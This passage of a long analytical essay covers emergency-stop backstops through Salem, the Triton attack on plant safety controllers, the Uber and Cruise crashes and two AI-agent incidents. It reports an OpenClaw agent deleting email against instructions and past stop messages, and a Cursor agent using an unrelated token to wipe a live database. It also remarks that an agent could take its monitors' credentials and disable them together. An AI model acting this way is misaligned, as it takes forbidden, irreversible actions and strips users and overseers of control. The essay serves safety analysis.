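The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. It also changed the requirements for other plants. In July 1983, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*, it ordered plants with Westinghouse or Babcock and Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. All plants had to test each trip device separately, because a test that operates both at once can pass when one is broken.

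A year later the NRC adopted a rule known as 10 CFR 50.62. It deals with an *anticipated transient without scram*, an expected kind of disturbance in which the reactor then fails to trip. The text in force in August 2026, which eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* reproduces, sets different requirements for different designs:

| Reactor | Required equipment |
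|---|---|
| All pressurized water reactors | A separate system that starts backup feedwater and stops the turbine |
| Pressurized water reactors by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox | Also a second scram system |
| Boiling water reactors | A second way to insert the control rods, a system that injects boron solution, and automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps |

The separate feedwater and turbine system and the second ways of inserting the rods must be independent of the normal trip system. They must also be *diverse*, meaning of a different kind, so that they do not share its design weaknesses. The requirement applies from the sensor's output to the last device in the chain, which covers nearly the whole stop path but allows the two systems to share sensors.

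Because Salem's reactors are Westinghouse designs, the rule requires equipment that limits the consequences if the rods stay up, but not a second scram system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule came too late, because other measures had already reduced the hazard.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that includes more flexible alternatives to prescriptive requirements. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers 17 main provisions without mentioning 50.62.

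### When the protection system is software

Digital protection systems make the Salem problem harder to avoid because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and can fail on the same input, whereas two breakers may wear at different rates. The NRC has had a policy on such failures since 1993. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff asked for more flexibility, including the option of having no diverse automatic system. The commissioners approved a revised version in May 2023.

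NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires an applicant to analyze each possible common-cause failure in the digital system. The applicant can then show that the failure is preventable, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little risk. If the risk is significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate, the plant needs a diverse backup. The backup may be automatic or manual, and it may use equipment below full safety grade if that equipment is reliable enough for the job.

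The policy separately requires the main control room to have displays and controls that the same software failure is unlikely to disable. Operators must be able to use them to start the most important safety functions. These controls would also help if an intruder had altered the protection software. The 2023 version lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant is comparably safe.

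### The case against a second path

A second stop path adds parts that can fail, and it can stop the machine when nothing is wrong. If two systems each cause a false trip once in ten years, and either can shut the plant down, there will be a false trip about every five years. Tests and trips also wear out equipment. Frequent operation was one of the suspected causes of the Salem failure, and the NRC's staff rejected a plan for weekly shunt trip tests because they would add wear. A good second system is also hard to design. An earlier NRC report considered a separate, diverse scram system but said that no one had proposed a completely acceptable design.

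False stops can also lead people to ignore real ones. Therac-25 operators were used to pressing a key to continue, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Salem, problems with other alarm panels had led operators to doubt the panel that signaled a reactor trip.

These drawbacks are a reason to keep the second path simple and to limit when it acts. The equipment that 50.62 requires for feedwater and the turbine responds only to conditions that suggest the normal trip has failed, so it should cause fewer false trips than if it duplicated every trip signal. The Therac-25's single-pulse circuit had one function and did not need information about the treatment plan. The 2023 policy also lets plants avoid the expense of a diverse system where the risk is small.

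Whether a second automatic stop is justified depends on the consequences of a false stop. A false stop on the Therac-20 meant a blown fuse and some lost time, whereas the lack of the same protection on the Therac-25 led to deaths. A reactor trip is more expensive, and stopping some machines is itself dangerous, so not every machine should have a second automatic stop. The case for one is strongest where the stopped state is safe and the main controller is too complex for anyone to show that it has no serious faults. The second path also has to remain separate over the years. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a look back after three decades, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

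## Triton: malware in a plant's emergency shutdown system

In 2017, hackers reached the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and altered their software. Security companies named the malware Triton or Trisis. The plant had a separate stop path, which the Therac-25 lacked, and each controller had three processors. Engineers had designed that redundancy to handle random part failures, and it offered little protection against someone who could reprogram all three processors at once.

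### Three processors and one vote

The plant, Petro Rabigh, is on the Red Sea coast and turns crude oil into fuels, plastics and antifreeze. Its ordinary control system keeps pressures and temperatures where the operators want them, and a separate safety instrumented system can shut equipment down. The safety controllers, Triconex units made by Schneider Electric, protected burners and sulfur recovery equipment, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic hydrogen sulfide. In a detailed 2019 account of the case, E&E News compared the controllers to a circuit breaker because they halt the process without waiting for a person to agree.

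*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains how such a controller sets its output. Its three processors run the same program and vote on the output in every cycle. Suppose the program should close a fuel valve when the pressure in a vessel exceeds 40 bar. If two processors calculate that the valve should close, but a flipped bit causes the third to calculate that it should stay open, the valve closes. The controller then treats the third processor as faulty and takes it out of service.

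Random faults prevent a shutdown only if at least two of the three processors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance at t hours after a proof test is about 3(λt)², which averages

(λT)².

With the λ and T used earlier, this is about 0.0003, 29 times lower than the 0.0088 for a single channel. If either of two independent channels can stop the plant, the figure is even lower, at 0.0001, but one faulty channel can then cause a needless shutdown. With two-out-of-three voting, a single bad processor can neither block a shutdown nor cause one. All these figures assume that the processors fail independently.

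### An unexplained shutdown in June

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, during Ramadan, a Triconex controller shut down part of the plant while a skeleton crew was on duty. Everything else seemed to be working normally. US prosecutors later alleged that a hacker had installed an early version of Triton on the controller minutes before the shutdown. But CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that the inquiry at the time covered only mechanical and engineering causes. The plant restarted after about a week, with the intruders still in its network.

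People involved disagree about who missed the attack. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown, said that Schneider had examined the controller and blamed a mechanical failure. E&E News reported that Schneider's specialists had run tests at the plant. In a statement published in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider denied being on site. The company said that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California, and that the loss of power had cleared their memory. The laboratory could check only whether the hardware worked, found no fault and sent the processors back.

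Both accounts imply that nobody had checked the controller for tampering before it went back into service. If Schneider's account is right, removing the processors had already destroyed the best evidence. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018) reports that Gary Williams, a Schneider manager, later recommended disconnecting a suspect machine's cables and communications but leaving it switched on. That cuts off the intruder's access and preserves the machine's memory for investigators.

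### The second shutdown and the discovery

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant. Engineers in the control room again saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the staff searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. They called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the oil company that part-owned the plant, and Gutmanis led the team's investigation.

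The team interviewed employees and at first could not rule out an insider. It then found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. Gutmanis thought the intruders had grown complacent after a long time in the network and left the tools behind. The malware had affected six controllers, although early public reports had mentioned only one or two.

The intruders tried to keep their access after the plant discovered them, a resistance that Salem's engineers did not face when they repaired their worn breakers. The intruders deleted traces of the malware, and when the plant began requiring login codes sent by text message, they changed the phone numbers on file to capture the codes. Prosecutors allege that they also broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

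### How the safety system lost its independence

A badly configured boundary let the intruders move from the office network to the plant network, although the two were supposed to be securely separated. From there they reached a workstation that communicated with the safety controllers, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX said the plant had not clearly defined which team was responsible for making sure the security controls were in place and effective.

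The last barrier was a physical key switch on each controller. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is set to "program", but not when it is set to "run". The switch is an interlock against remote tampering, because only someone at the plant in Saudi Arabia can turn the key. But staff had left some controllers in "program", and the intruders were able to overwrite only those.

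Triple redundancy could not make up for this because the three processors must run the same program. An engineer who changes a shutdown limit has to change it in all three, so anyone who takes over the programming function can give them all the same wrong limit. If an intruder raised the limit in the earlier example from 40 bar to 80, then at 60 bar all three processors would vote to leave the valve open. The vote only compares the processors with each other, so it cannot reveal a shared error. The programming function is the coupling factor in this common-cause failure, and adding processors would not help. An AI agent that obtained the credentials of all its monitors could likewise disable them together.

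The intrusion also weakened the separation between the safety system and the control system. US government analysts, quoted by SecurityWeek, warned that people could be physically harmed if both systems were degraded at once. Investigators at Petro Rabigh concluded that the hackers had also breached the control system, so they might have been able to create a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. Dragos cautioned that this would have been much harder than forcing a needless shutdown. The attackers would have needed detailed knowledge of the process, and any remaining physical safeguards could still have prevented the damage.

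### The check that exposed the intruders

Petro Rabigh hired the US security company FireEye, whose Mandiant unit investigated the August shutdown. Mandiant found that the processors' copies of the program had failed a validation check, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The check compared the processors' code, whereas the vote compares their outputs. When the check failed, the controllers put the process in its safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

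Schneider said the controllers had worked as designed, while Gutmanis said the plant "got lucky". Both descriptions fit the evidence. Schneider had designed the controllers to stop the process when they detected a dangerous inconsistency, and they did so twice. But the attackers' mistake had caused the inconsistency, and malware that altered all three processors consistently might have passed the check. The June shutdown also shows that a safe stop does not reveal an intruder unless someone treats an unexplained stop as possible evidence of an attack.

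### Establishing the cause

FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyberattack Against Infrastructure Likely From Nation State* (2017) lists some of its reasons. Triton had modified the controllers' memory, which could have made the validation check fail, and the failure happened while the attackers were using it. FireEye also thought it unlikely that existing or external conditions alone had caused the failure. Barr had reasoned similarly about Toyota, from a possible mechanism and the lack of a better explanation. FireEye's case was stronger, however, because investigators had the malware and knew the attackers had been using it at the time.

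Schneider first believed that the malware had not exploited any vulnerability in its products, and Dragos initially reported the same. SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* reports that Schneider then told customers Triton had used a previously unknown flaw in some older versions. Schneider still argued that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed its advice on the key switch. That argument shifts blame to the customer, but Dragos and E&E News also describe the switch position as necessary for the attack.

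The date of the break-in is less certain. Prosecutors say the hacking began in May 2017. Williams thought the intrusion might have started about two years before the August attack, and Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, dated it to 2014. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing different intruders, since responders also found unrelated malware that had been at the plant for years.

### From an internet address to an indictment

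Investigators at first suspected Iran. CyberX believed that Iran had developed the malware, and a hacking group linked to the Iranian government was found to have probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But in October 2018, FireEye tied the intrusion to a Moscow research institute known as CNIIHM or TsNIIKhM. It had traced some of the intruders' activity to an internet address registered to the institute, and someone had used that address to browse public reports on Triton. It also linked some of the activity to an individual there. FireEye had "high confidence" in the connection but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton itself. It inferred only that the institute probably had the necessary expertise. FireEye could not rule out that employees had acted without the institute's approval, but it found this less plausible.

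The US Treasury went further and sanctioned the institute in October 2020. According to Threatpost, the Treasury held the institute responsible for building customized tools that enabled the attack. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2020), gave as its legal ground that the institute had knowingly undermined cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government.

In March 2022, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Gladkikh and others designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal, and that they caused two emergency shutdowns when the malware malfunctioned. They then allegedly tried and failed to hack a US company that ran similar refineries. Two of the three charges carry sentences of up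 to 20 years.

The indictment's account of what the group did and intended is an allegation. Prosecutors say the group wanted to be able to cause physical damage, whereas Williams said in 2018 that the purpose was still unknown. The physical evidence supports the prosecutors' account of the two shutdowns but does less to establish what the attackers planned to do next. They could have been preparing to cause damage immediately, or keeping access for use in a later conflict.

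### Separating safety from control since 2017

Operators had practical reasons for connecting these systems. Dragos notes that a shared network saves on wiring and support, puts safety data on the operators' screens and lets the two systems share sensor readings. Remote access lets engineers work without going to the safety workstation. Its analysis compares several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Access for an intruder on the control network | Drawback for the operator |
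|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Can attack the safety controllers directly | Weak protection |
| "Read-only" firewall, with the safety workstation behind it | Can read data, unless the firewall has a weakness | Engineers must go to the safety workstation to change the program |
| One-way gateway | Can receive data but has no return path through the gateway | Engineers cannot make changes through the gateway |
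| Completely separate network | No network route to the safety controllers | Ordinary control cannot use the safety sensors' data |

Diaz and Peixoto argue in *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* that separating the two systems with an air gap, meaning no network connection between them, also adds upkeep. They work for Emerson, which sells automation equipment, but the concern is reasonable because each system then has its own defenses to maintain.

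Official advice has nevertheless favored isolation. In a December 2017 alert, now on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website, the Canadian government recommended removing and securing the controller's key and displaying an alarm whenever the switch is in "program". In its 2022 notice, the FBI also recommended the alarm, along with regular audits of the keys. It said safety systems should always be on isolated networks, with a one-way gateway for any application that needs their data. Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

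IEC 61511, the main international standard for these systems, gained a clause on security vulnerabilities in 2016, the year before the attack, according to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*. The set of standards that IEC (2026) published in February still contains that edition, with an amendment from 2017. A 2024 technical report by the International Society of Automation gives more detailed advice. It treats random failures and deliberate attacks as threats to address at every stage of a safety system's life, according to Bassett's *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2025).

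In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in several other countries published broader guidance on connecting industrial systems. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* says that connections allow real-time analysis, predictive maintenance and remote monitoring but also introduce risks. NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) describes the eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, so operators still have to decide how much separation they need.

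Plant operators cannot rely on the key switch alone. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports flaws in the Triconex network module that an attacker could exploit even with the key in "run". It recommends firewalls that restrict what even the safety workstation can send to the controller.

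## Uber and Cruise: automated cars that braked too late or moved after stopping

Uber switched off an independent safeguard in its own test cars, for understandable technical reasons, whereas the hackers at Petro Rabigh had to break into the plant to tamper with one. The safeguard was Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software drove. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a Volvo SUV that was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

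### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had recorded its sensor data and its software's decisions, so investigators had much better evidence than the experts in the Toyota cases. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
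|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software planned to steer around her |
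| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator took the steering wheel |

The software tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. One reason is that each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to work out her direction. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

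### False stops and missed stops

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. Other vehicles had already hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false braking.

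The operator got no warning when the suppression began. When the suppression ended, the car would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules affected the impact speed. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 30 to 35 mph. Uber quadrupled that limit after the crash. With the higher limit and the same maximum of 0.71 g, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves, but they suggest that ending the suppression would have helped only a little unless Uber also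 raised the limit.

A simple threshold describes the choice between false and missed stops. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm that braking would then prevent, and F the harm from braking hard for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If M is 1,000 times F, the car should brake once p exceeds about 0.1%. Uber's reluctance to brake would make sense if its software raised many thousands of false alarms for every real hazard, because p would then be tiny. The second rule, not braking hard once a crash is unavoidable, is harder to defend because it treats M as zero, even though a slower impact usually does less harm. Uber could also have reduced F by braking moderately while the software checked the hazard.

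After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so this result does not show that the change would work as well at the old speed.

### Who may switch off a safeguard

The Volvo's own system, City Safety, could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. City Safety would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency, but it would have braked hard straight away. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

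Volvo stood to benefit from a good result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, reduced these doubts by driving the same model at the same speed towards a dummy with a bicycle. The test car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

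Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running the two systems together. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake controller had no rule for which system should prevail if both sent commands. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on priority rules, so City Safety could stay on.

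The harder problem was who had the authority to turn off Volvo's emergency braking. Uber's automated-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The people developing the new system could therefore remove an independent check on their own work, with Volvo's cooperation and without approval from a separate team. The NTSB faulted Uber for removing this layer of protection without replacing everything it could do. A stricter rule would let developers disable a safeguard only after someone outside their team had confirmed that the replacement performed at least as well. Until then, they could test at a speed where losing the safeguard mattered less. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department separate from development.

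The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman. The NTSB said an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber for relying on her so heavily. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars. The smaller crew, the suppression and the lack of Volvo's automatic braking all made the company more dependent on a single operator. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

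### How the Cruise car stopped and then moved

In the Cruise accident, the car stopped within two seconds but then moved again with a person underneath. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

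Exponent's analysis is in the documents that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. It gives this sequence, counted from the moment the bumper touched her:

1. After 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel ran over her.
2. After 1.78 seconds, the car came to a stop, which lasted less than a tenth of a second.
3. After 1.83 seconds, it started moving again to pull over.
4. After 3.8 seconds, its traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.
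5. After 5.8 seconds, the software registered that the left rear wheel was out of step with the others. It treated this as a vehicle fault and ordered an immediate stop.
6. After 8.8 seconds, the car came to rest. It had reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car pulled over because its software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision. The software located the impact from its most recent tracking data. Just before contact, the woman was lying in the road, and the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision Cruise's rules called for the car to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

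Such a maneuver is meant to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which a car that cannot continue its trip poses as little danger as possible. Getting out of traffic usually serves that goal. Here the maneuver caused a new danger because the software had misjudged where the woman was when it chose to move. The rules already treated any struck object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so recognizing her as a pedestrian would not have changed the response.

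A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misjudged the collision.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never tracked them. A check on the wheels, which did not depend on recognizing a person, triggered the stop that ended the dragging. Like the shunt trip at Salem, it worked because it was a different kind of device from the one that had failed. But Cruise had designed it to find mechanical faults, and it took four seconds to act after the car started moving again.

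Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which paid for the work. The public version of the report is also redacted (Koopman, 2024), so outsiders cannot check most of the thresholds and rules behind the collision response.

### How partial disclosure hid the second movement

Cruise had the logs it needed, but the way it handled them delayed regulators in understanding the cause. The first news stories blamed Cruise for the accident without mentioning the Nissan, so executives concentrated on correcting them with a short video that ended before the car pulled over. Staff also drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. They did not yet know that this was wrong.

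An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met regulators and city officials later that day. Quinn Emanuel lawyers who reviewed Cruise's conduct found that its staff played or tried to play the full video in these meetings but did not mention the dragging to the mayor's office, NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In those three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's early messages to some regulators said only that the car stopped after hitting her.

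The Cruise car's error was to move again after its first stop. Someone who knew only about that stop would reasonably have blamed the Nissan's driver and seen no need to examine how Cruise's cars behave after a collision. NHTSA received the full video within hours, but the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the accident. Cruise then hired Quinn Emanuel and Exponent, whose findings became public only in January 2024.

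Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and errors of judgment. But its lawyers had not interviewed the regulators, so their account of the meetings rests mainly on what Cruise's employees remembered and wrote down.

### When standing still is the hazard

Cruise had good reason to make its cars pull over, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights and disrupted mobile phone networks. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

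Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, observed that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other, which is hard to fix if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

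This was a common-cause failure because the cars all depended on the same remote staff. If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive each minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. A company that has people approve its AI agents' actions could face the same problem if one outage made thousands of agents ask for approval at once.

Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo also planned a software update to make the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update should reduce requests, but it increases the risk that a car will proceed when it should have waited.

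The consequences could be worse in a larger emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire, and Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In July 2026, NHTSA publicly called on developers to address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Its letter describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

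### Choosing a safe state from doubtful evidence

Neither stopping in place nor pulling over is always safe, so the software has to choose between them, sometimes just after its perception has failed. Cruise's software based its choice on where the impact had occurred, although it had tracked the woman only intermittently for most of the three seconds before contact, which was itself a warning. A more cautious rule would keep a car still after a collision until the software or a person could account for everyone the car had recently tracked nearby.

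The software could also give more weight to evidence from sources other than the cameras and lidar. The Cruise car's traction control reacted two seconds before the wheel check did. Traction control also activates on slippery roads, so stopping the car every time would cause many unnecessary stops. But activation within a few seconds of a collision is a strong sign that something is wrong, and an unnecessary stop at that point does little harm.

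Whether it is safer for the car to stay put or pull over also depends on what the software can't determine. If a person may be under the car, any movement could cause severe injury, while waiting mostly delays traffic. At a dark traffic light, the car may still have good information about the road around it, and it can often reach the curb without crossing the intersection. It then needs less help from remote staff. Senator Markey (2026) investigated the companies' remote operations and found that these workers' qualifications differed widely.

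A stopped car may not stay safe for long. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, described Waymos that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours. Those cars needed to leave the road while they still had enough charge.

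## AI agents that outran their users: the OpenClaw inbox and the PocketOS database

The stranded Waymos were waiting for instructions, whereas in February 2026 an AI agent kept deleting its user's email while she sent it repeated messages telling it to stop. The user was Summer Yue, a director of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta. Her agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes instructions through chat apps and runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini.

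Yue had used the agent for weeks on a small test inbox before she gave it access to her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails.

### Four messages in three minutes

OpenClaw posted its commands in the chat as it ran them. Yue's screenshot shows one with a comment describing a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Her own messages appear between the commands. OpenClaw had a stop command that bypassed the model, but it responded only to certain exact words:

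| Time | Yue's message | On the old list of stop phrases? | On the list after the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The old list of stop phrases appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code. It had six entries: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The command "/stop" also worked. The harness ignored capitalization but did not allow extra words, so if Yue's copy used the same list, "STOP" would have ended the run but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not. The developers added her last two phrases in that change. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, also added "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

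Like the Lexus button that drivers had to hold for three seconds, this stop worked only for someone who already knew the procedure. The matching was strict because people also use the word "stop" in ordinary requests, such as asking an assistant to stop a newsletter, and a looser rule would abort work that nobody wanted to end.

A message that was not on the list went to the agent as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), the default in January was to hold such messages until the current run finished and then deliver them together. The openclaw-optimization notes on running the program describe how a message sent while the agent was working through eight tool calls started a new turn only after all eight. With that setting, Yue's messages would have reached the model after it had finished deleting.

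### Why killing the process worked

An ordinary chat message goes into the same loop of model and harness that is misbehaving, so Yue needed a way to stop the agent from outside that loop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that she ran to the Mac mini and later told the agent that she could not stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host". The loop and the message queue were both part of the program running there, so she could kill it even if neither was working. This also ended the deletions. The agent had commented about looping until everything old was gone, but that loop ran on the Mac mini, which had to send each batch of deletions to the mail service.

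This stop required her to be near the computer. To stop an agent on a rented server, a user would need a way to kill its processes remotely without the agent's help.

OpenClaw has since changed its default. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a message sent during a run now reaches the model before its next decision, but commands already running are allowed to finish. A user who doesn't type a listed stop phrase still depends on the model to comply. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to kill commands left running in the background, so stopping those also depends on the model.

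### Compaction and the lost instruction

Yue blamed the unwanted deletions on *context compaction*. When a conversation nears the limit of how much text the model can process at once, called its context window, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. The full conversation stays on disk, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains, but the model works from the summary and the recent messages. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

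Her explanation is plausible because she gave the instruction before the agent read the inbox, so it would have been among the oldest text. The screenshot cannot confirm this, because it does not show the summary. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) adds the guess that the agent reverted to how it had handled the test inbox.

Compaction is a poor explanation for the failed stop messages, which were the newest text in the conversation. Three other explanations remain:

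- The chat app never delivered them to OpenClaw. channel15's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) states as fact that Telegram's interface failed to register them, but gives no evidence in its account. The screenshot shows only that the messages appeared in the chat.
- The harness held them in its queue. The code and the default setting support this explanation, but it is unclear which setting Yue was using.
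- The model read them and carried on. Lee and colleagues found this kind of non-compliance in their tests of halt messages, and the screenshot does not rule it out.

The queue is the likeliest explanation, because it requires only that the program worked as its developers had documented.

The instruction "Don't act until I tell you" resembles an interlock, but it restrains an agent only while the model has it in its input and follows it. With permission to read the mail but not delete it, OpenClaw could have made the same suggestions, and compaction could not have removed that limit. OpenClaw now tries to preserve the user's current request through each compaction, though its documentation warns that older details and pending requests can still be lost.

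### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Yue could at least see the deletions happening and had time to run. PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026 before anyone could have reacted. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave this account, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retell:

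1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a place for testing changes away from the live service, when it found that its credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request. The volume held the live database.
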